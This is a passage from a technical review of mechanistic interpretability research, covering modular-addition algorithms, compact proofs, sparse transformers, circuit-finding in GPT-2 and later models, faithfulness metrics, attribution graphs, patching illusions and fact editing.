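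Circles in a network's embedding matrix are not enough to show that it uses the algorithm Nanda and colleagues described, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues compared two networks trained to add modulo 59. One was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had constant attention, which does not vary with the input. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but only the standard one used the Clock.

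The network with constant attention used an algorithm called Pizza, which takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5, and both pairs add up to 6. Pairs that reach 6 by going past 12, such as 8 and 10, have midpoints on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint lies on.

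The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the sums differ. This weakness appears in the formulas for the score of a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, so the correct answer's score depends on the difference between them. Zhong and colleagues measure this dependence with distance irrelevance, which compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference with how much it varies over all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation, as expected for the Pizza. Their other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to the first and second inputs' vectors affect a score.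 The effects are the same in the Pizza, which averages the vectors, but generally differ in the Clock, which multiplies them.

| Measure | Expected for the Clock | Expected for the Pizza | Standard network | Constant-attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Well below 100% | Near 100% | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Testing only the Clock formula could have been misleading. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in its scores, while the Pizza formula explained about 99%. The network's embeddings also contained three other circles that had little influence on its answers. With only these three circles, the network's accuracy was 16.7%.

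Changing a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others did not use circles at all. Knowing the task and the training data is therefore not enough to know the algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of neurons gives high scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, for example every fourth number, and the groups' combined scores single out the answer. The abstract description and the more detailed Clock or Pizza description can both be correct. But predicting which sums a network is likely to get wrong requires the more detailed description, because the Pizza has particular difficulty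 with nearly opposite numbers.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an account of a network's mechanism to prove how accurate it must be. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward block, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

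All the models work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues converted this account into 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a computation on a model's weights and a proof that the result cannot exceed the model's true accuracy.

The simplest proof runs the model on every list. A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. In the list 12, 60, 35, 7, for example, the correct answer is 60. If the model succeeds when 12 is the only distractor besides the final 7, and also when 35 is, then it must succeed when both are present, because a mixture of distractors is no worse than the worst of them. The shorter proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers.

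The remaining 100 strategies save more work by using more of the mechanism, for example by treating the attention table as a single pattern that depends only on the number's size. Any part of the model that the account leaves out must be given the value that would reduce accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation.

| Proof strategy | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
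|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full account of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without separating averages from variation | 34.9% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The last two rows show that the strength of a guarantee can also depend greatly on how the proof combines its parts. When two terms depend on the same number, finding the worst case for each separately may involve using two different values for that number at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this error by moving the average of one term into the other, which leaves less variation to treat separately. The guarantees were also tighter in models that fitted the single-pattern description of attention more closely, even when the proofs were similar in length. *Evaluating Explanations*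 (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

Patching experiments and faithfulness scores describe a network's behaviour on the inputs tested. A compact proof also covers untested inputs, because it allows for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have, not just their typical effect. Apart from running every input, it is the only evidence considered so far that supports a claim about the full set of inputs.

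A guarantee of at least 95.3% accuracy does not prove that the model never fails, since it might still be wrong on about 790,000 lists. A proof also needs a formal definition of success. This exists for "outputs the largest number", but no formal definition yet covers everything people mean by "refuses harmful requests".

The main technical barrier is that small unexplained errors compound. The attention table is the product of several matrices, and one pattern describes the whole product well. When Gross and colleagues approximated the matrices one by one to save computation, each error was small. But the proof had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way, so the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee was useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors usually don't build up in practice. A large model has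 many more layers, as well as the feedforward blocks and normalisation that the models they studied lacked. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could use only a few channels of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many channels.

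They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part was held at its average activation. At the same level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal, which determines the closing mark.

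For another task, counting how deeply lists are nested, Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict failures they had not yet seen. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should therefore make it close too many brackets, and a very long list should dilute the signal and make it close too few. Both failures occurred, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability. These correct predictions are stronger evidence than a good score on the original prompts because they were made before the test.

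The ablation checks are less conclusive. The circuits were sufficient partly by construction, since the search kept whatever the task needed. Gao and colleagues also found that ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary too. But the sufficiency test, which held the rest of the model at its average activations, is easier to pass than causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing replaces those activations with ones from other inputs and swaps any values that the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits did not fully meet this stricter standard.

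Gao and colleagues also used examples of each task to find the circuits, rather than reading them from the weights alone, which they hope will be possible for simple circuits. The four main components for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the model, nine of which belong to the circuit. The main channels for counting brackets have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without examples. They also chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity.

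Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change onto the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test. They suggest building a sparse counterpart of this kind for a narrow area such as refusal or deception, but have not yet done so.

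*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights. It finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

### Dividing up the weights of ordinary models

Parameter decomposition tries to make the weights of an existing model readable without retraining the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

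W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

Each piece measures how far an input vector x points in the direction v and adds that amount of the direction u to the output. If x has no component in the direction v, the piece adds nothing.

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. The training procedure selects for pieces that add up to the original weights and are individually simple, with as few as possible needed for any one input. It should also be possible to remove any combination of the unneeded pieces without changing the output. This condition excludes pairs of pieces that cancel each other out, because removing only one of them would change the output.

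*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the method, tested random combinations of removals. The 2026 version searches for the removals that do the most damage. This resembles pessimal ablation, but the search can miss the worst case, so passing the test is not a proof. The method also uses particular inputs to determine which pieces are needed, so the result depends on the chosen text as well as the weights.

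Bushnaq and colleagues applied the new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Earlier versions had been applied only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2. The pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. Two of them together detect "it" followed by a linking verb such as "is". An analysis of one head at a time, like that of Elhage and colleagues, could therefore divide a single computation among several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. They present it as a proof of concept.

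*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extends parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model. The method limits how the weights can be divided by tying each piece to features that the piece reads from or writes to the model's activations. The paper reports that the pieces recover mechanisms behind the known circuit for indirect object identification. But the set of features is not unique either, and a different set might lead to a different division of the weights.

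## Experiments that intervene on circuits

Nobody can yet read most behaviours of an ordinary language model from its weights, so researchers usually look for circuits by experiment. They change the activations of components while the model runs, identify the components where this affects the output, and work out what those components do. The most studied example is a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

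### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". They made the sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the score for the correct name minus the score for the other name. It averaged 3.56, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

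Each sentence was paired with a second sentence that used the same template but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name appears twice in the second sentence, so it has no single correct answer. Patching in its activations therefore removes the information the task depends on but keeps most other information.

Ordinary activation patching affects everything downstream of a component. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which components affect the answer directly, so they developed path patching, which changes only the signal that a component sends along chosen routes. They began at the output and worked backwards:

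1. They patched the direct route from each head to the logits. Three heads in the last few layers lowered the logit difference sharply when patched. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate test using the heads' weights, the name they received was among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
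2. They patched the routes into those heads' queries, which determine where the heads attend. Four earlier heads had a large effect. Patching all four made the copying heads attend more to "John".
3. They patched the routes into the four heads' values and found heads that detect the repeated name. These heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Changing the position information in their output caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the four heads themselves. Changing the name but not its position caused less than 8%.

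The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
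| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Path patching identified which heads matter and which other heads they influence. The descriptions of the heads' roles also rely on attention patterns, weights and tests on random text. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the model is incomplete because their circuit omits the feedforward blocks, although the model could not do the task when they ablated all of the feedforward blocks after the first layer.

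### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average activation over the three-name prompts. If F is the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit, their measure of faithfulness is

|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

This is 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

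Faithfulness would not reveal a second circuit that does the same job. Suppose a model has two separate circuits and answers correctly if either one works. Each circuit would be perfectly faithful, but an account of only one would miss half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured completeness. They removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and compared what was left:

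incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has a small value for every K. In the example, removing the first circuit leaves none of the explanation, but the model still works.

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added heads one at a time to maximise the gap found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The heads in these sets usually came from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads had in common. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, but even random sets showed that it was incomplete.

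Their third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to affect its output. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. With those other heads removed, removing the head itself changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. Since the circuit finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as one saying that she had a good day. On these prompts, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated "John" instead caused almost no errors. This is some evidence that the account applies to new inputs. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody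 could have thought of these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the circuit fails on them.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. In the example of two parallel circuits, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A component that both circuits depend on would be necessary but not sufficient. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) relates this distinction to the direction of patching. Copying a disrupted activation into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, and copying a normal activation into a disrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

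A circuit that is sufficient for refusal may be enough for studying one way in which the model refuses. But to assess whether an attacker could disable refusals by damaging the circuit, researchers need to know whether it is necessary.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. Independence requires the model's performance with the circuit removed to be unrelated to the full model's performance. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than a randomly added one.

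They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr models, whose correct circuits are known in advance. The other four were for continuing repeated text (induction), predicting the next variable name in a description of a Python function (docstring), identifying indirect objects, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year (greater-than).

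| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits came from very small transformers, while the indirect object and greater-than circuits came from GPT-2 small. Shi and colleagues found that they could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making the circuit less faithful. This result for minimality does not contradict that of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than connections and could choose which other heads to remove first.

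The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. So the published circuits do include important parts of the model, even though they are incomplete and contain unnecessary connections.

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests if they find no significant difference or relationship, respectively, so a weak test could pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. They also found that necessity was hard to judge from damage alone. When they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, disrupting the whole model did less damage than disrupting either the indirect object circuit or the greater-than circuit alone. This pattern disappeared when they set activations to zero instead.

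### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure for the indirect object circuit depends on several choices that Wang and colleagues had to make. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) changed these choices while keeping the circuit the same.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads | Connections between heads | Much higher |
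| Replacement value | Average over three-name prompts | Value from one three-name prompt | Lower, though significantly so only for heads |
| Distinguish token positions? | Yes | No | Lower |
| Prompts in the average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Calculation | Average the logit differences, then take the percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The order of averaging and dividing can change a circuit's score because the model is more confident on some prompts than others. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a score of 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

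Wang and colleagues described their circuit as connections at particular token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis is to ablate everything except those connections. When Miller and colleagues did this, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This suggests that the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens that preference. Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match a model on average but misrepresent it on many prompts.

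Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with the Tracr model that computes the fraction of x's in a text. One of its connections tells an attention head the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this signal with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the signal to zero removes the position information, and the connection becomes essential. An earlier comparison of automatic circuit-finding methods used replacement from another prompt to find circuits, but zeroing to define the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

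In the same way, averages over three-name prompts still indicate that the next word should be a name, so the circuit explains only how the model chooses between names. A refusal circuit could have a similar gap. If researchers replaced every activation outside the circuit with its average over harmful requests, those activations would still indicate that the request was harmful. The circuit might then pass the test without including the part of the model that detects harm.

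### Different circuits with the same performance

Méloux and colleagues showed, by listing them, that small networks can contain many circuits that pass the same test. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran the circuit-finding method ACDC on three separate samples for each condition, which produced 15 circuits per model, or 75 in total.

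Circuits for rare and common words had somewhat different connections, but so did circuits from separate runs on the same band, so the differences may not mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on a band. Yet when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the samples used for the other runs, it was 99% to 102% as accurate as on its own sample.

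The circuits also did well on tests of sufficiency and necessity. In all but the smallest model, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases, and to at most one correct answer in 225 in the other six. Different circuits can all be necessary because they overlap, so removing one also removes connections that the others use.

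To see what the circuits had in common, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each connection appeared in. In the largest model, the connections common to all five recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Adding those found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of it in every model except the smallest. Connections found for only one band recovered no accuracy by themselves. When added to the common core, they helped with other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own.

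The mechanism was more stable than the list of connections. Previous token heads were concentrated in the common core in every model, and induction heads were concentrated there in the three largest. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that the model copies text using these heads than the claim that it uses one exact set of connections.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different components, and the methods found the difference. A smaller experiment on matching verbs to their subjects mostly agreed with the copying results. But both tasks are simple, and they did not examine individual features or token positions, where rare and common words might still follow different routes.

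Bayat Makou and colleagues found another reason to be careful with published scores. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit, so the test includes connections that the circuit diagram leaves out. Keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed ones. The researchers recommend testing the listed connections alone, repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

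### A common benchmark

Researchers had usually tested their methods on different tasks with different scores, which made the methods hard to compare. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a common set of tasks, paired prompts and scores. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, with language models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Part of the test data is private so that researchers cannot tune their methods to it.

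The first of its two tracks asks methods to find circuits. Its faithfulness score is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve of f against size, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

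A circuit with f = 1.5 performs better than the full model. This is a good result under the performance ratio, but under the distance the extra 0.5 is an error. A circuit could reach this value by leaving out heads that lower the correct answer's score, like the negative name movers. The distance is therefore the better measure for a claim about how the model works.

A version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several inputs between the two prompts did best overall. On Llama 3.1, its distance was 0.01 for indirect object identification and 0.22 for the harder science questions, compared with 0.74 for random circuits on both. A method that is almost perfect on indirect object identification, researchers' favourite task, can thus be much less accurate on another.

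Measuring the exact effect of patching each connection gave the best result for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, however, its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the gradient method. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing several together.

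In the second track, methods must find variables, such as whether an addition requires carrying a one. Distributed alignment search, which trains on the proposed algorithm, did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's original dimensions. Even with the best method, Llama 3.1 and the proposed algorithm agreed after up to 84% of swaps for the position of the answer to a science question, but only 65% for the carried one.

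Later entries improved some circuit scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging several methods and from discarding connections that help on some samples and hurt on others. Discarding these connections gave one of the lowest (best) distances for indirect object identification in GPT-2, but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where an earlier method had scored 0.09. The team that averaged methods submitted results only for the two smallest models, and its paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), acknowledges that the approach may not work as well elsewhere. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that another method, RelP, had the lowest distance on three tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second lowest on two.

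A good score on the circuit track shows that a method has found important connections, but not that anyone has explained them correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out this gap and proposes a benchmark for explanations that uses InterpBench models because their components have known roles.

### Attribution graphs

Heads and feedforward blocks are large units, and each may do several jobs. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, instead trace how individual features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. It has five steps:

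1. Train a replacement for the feedforward blocks. This replacement, a cross-layer transcoder, consists of sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reproduce the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The original model with its feedforward blocks swapped for these features is the replacement model.
2. Correct the replacement for the chosen prompt. The features do not reproduce the original outputs exactly, so the researchers add the difference at every layer and token position as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their original values. The corrected model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt.
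3. Calculate the connections. With attention and scaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on the input to another is linear. It equals the first feature's activation multiplied by the total weight of the routes between them.
4. Prune the graph. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers keep only the features and connections with the most influence on the output. They then group related features by hand.
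5. Test the result in the original model by suppressing or adding a group of features and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in the second step, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is right. If much of the influence passes through error terms, the graph shows where the explanation is incomplete but not what is missing. The replacement could also reach the right result by a different process from the original model's, which is why the interventions in the last step matter.

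Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or through a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

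The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features that promote the name of a capital activated features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to the "Austin" features.

To test the two-step route, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model. The "Austin" features became weaker, and the model named other state capitals. They also replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the direct association had determined the answer, replacing the Texas features should have made little difference, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

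This is good evidence that, on this prompt, the model used an intermediate representation of the state. It does not show that the model always answers such questions in two steps, and the direct route might matter more for other cities. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model moved information between particular words. It leaves out inactive features too, even when the reason they are inactive is important. For example, a graph of a successful jailbreak might not show the refusal features that failed to activate.

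Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the cases they published are successes, and that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Attribution graphs can therefore support detailed claims about selected prompts, but an auditor cannot expect a useful explanation for every worrying output.

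### Patching through a dormant route

A patch can change the output in the predicted way without taking the route the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this can happen when a patch changes an activation vector along only one direction, as in distributed alignment search.

Their point is easiest to see in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units and the output are

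h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the information travels only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to it but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂. Patching along the shared direction adds half of the difference, 2, to each unit. This changes h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used variation in a disconnected unit, h₁, to activate a dormant one, h₂. Yet it seems to have found where the network stores x, because the source input would have produced the same output.

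Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in language models, both for indirect object identification and for factual recall. In one feedforward layer of GPT-2 small, patching along a trained direction changed which name the model gave. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. That part cannot affect the output on its own, so the patch must have depended on a combination like the one in the example. However, a direction in the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers passed their checks.

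In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad. Networks can spread a concept over many units, and a direction that represents it correctly may also have one part that has no effect on later layers and another that is nearly dormant. The test would then reject a good explanation. They also attribute the examples in language models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

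The reply is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because someone can split it into such parts. But a successful patch is still not sufficient evidence of the normal mechanism, since the patch in the three-unit network succeeds perfectly. Researchers can also check whether the patched values occur in ordinary use. In the example, h₂ is always zero unless someone patches it. This check would be useful for a claim that a direction controls refusal, because an intervention might stop refusals through a route that no ordinary prompt activates.

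### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to change the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring them in feedforward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect, and editing the weights of one of these blocks could make the model give a different city.

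Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layers to edit in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work better at layers where tracing has a larger effect. They found almost no such relationship. Edits often succeeded at layers that tracing did not identify, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. They also tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing and strengthening facts. Tracing was related to success for one of them, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

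This does not show that causal tracing gives wrong answers, because tracing measures whether restoring an activation helps the model recover a fact, while editing tests whether a weight change can override the fact. An edit can add a new signal that outweighs the original one without changing the place where the model stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that some weight edits may work through dormant routes like those in their patching experiments. In either case, a successful edit is weak evidence that the researchers found the original mechanism.

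Later work suggests that localisation can help if it identifies a mechanism and not just a place with a large effect. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to change when removing or editing facts. Changes to the components that look up a fact held up better when the question came in a different format, and made the fact harder for the model to relearn. The usual tests of an edit might miss this advantage, because an edit can change the answer to the original question and still leave the old fact available through another question.

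## Interactions between components

A model that can still recall a fact after an edit meant to replace it probably has more than one route to that fact. Ablating components one at a time can miss the extra routes, because each test leaves the other components in place. The effect of ablating several components at once depends on how they interact.

### Measuring an interaction

Take two parts of a network. Let f(1,1) be the output when both work, f(1,0) and f(0,1) the output when only the first or only the second works, and f(0,0) the output when the experimenter ablates both. The interaction between them is

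f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction between two components equals the loss from removing the first, plus the loss from removing the second, minus the loss from removing both. It is zero when the separate losses add up to the joint loss.

The table applies the formula to the two-input unit from earlier, which computes OR or AND depending on its threshold. Both inputs are initially on. The last row shows a unit that just adds its inputs.

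| Unit | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | Loss from removing one input | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The OR unit has a negative interaction because each input can replace the other, so removing them one at a time makes both look useless. The AND unit has a positive interaction because neither input works without the other. Removing them one at a time gives two losses of 1, although removing both loses only 1 in total. Single removals also cannot distinguish the AND unit from the sum, since each removal causes a loss of 1 in both.

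The size of an interaction depends on how researchers measure the output. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and the logit difference in favour of refusing is 0 without two particular heads. Each head adds 3 to that difference, so the interaction measured on the logits is zero and the heads look independent. But the probability of refusal is 50% with neither head, 95.3% with one and 99.8% with both. Measured on probabilities, the interaction is −0.41 and the heads look redundant.

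Testing pairs can also miss interactions. If any one of three parts is enough to produce the output, removing two of them changes nothing, and the interaction between those two is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Removing all three does change the output.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In the circuit for indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues found that ablating all three name mover heads, which copy the correct name, lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching, which prevents the other heads from responding to the change, had suggested a much larger loss.

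They repeated their search with the name movers removed and identified the eight heads with the largest direct influence on the answer. In the intact model, four of these backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the wrong name. Someone labelling heads from the intact model would therefore have had little reason to list these last four as backups.

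Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

### The Hydra effect

Dropout is not necessary for this compensation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

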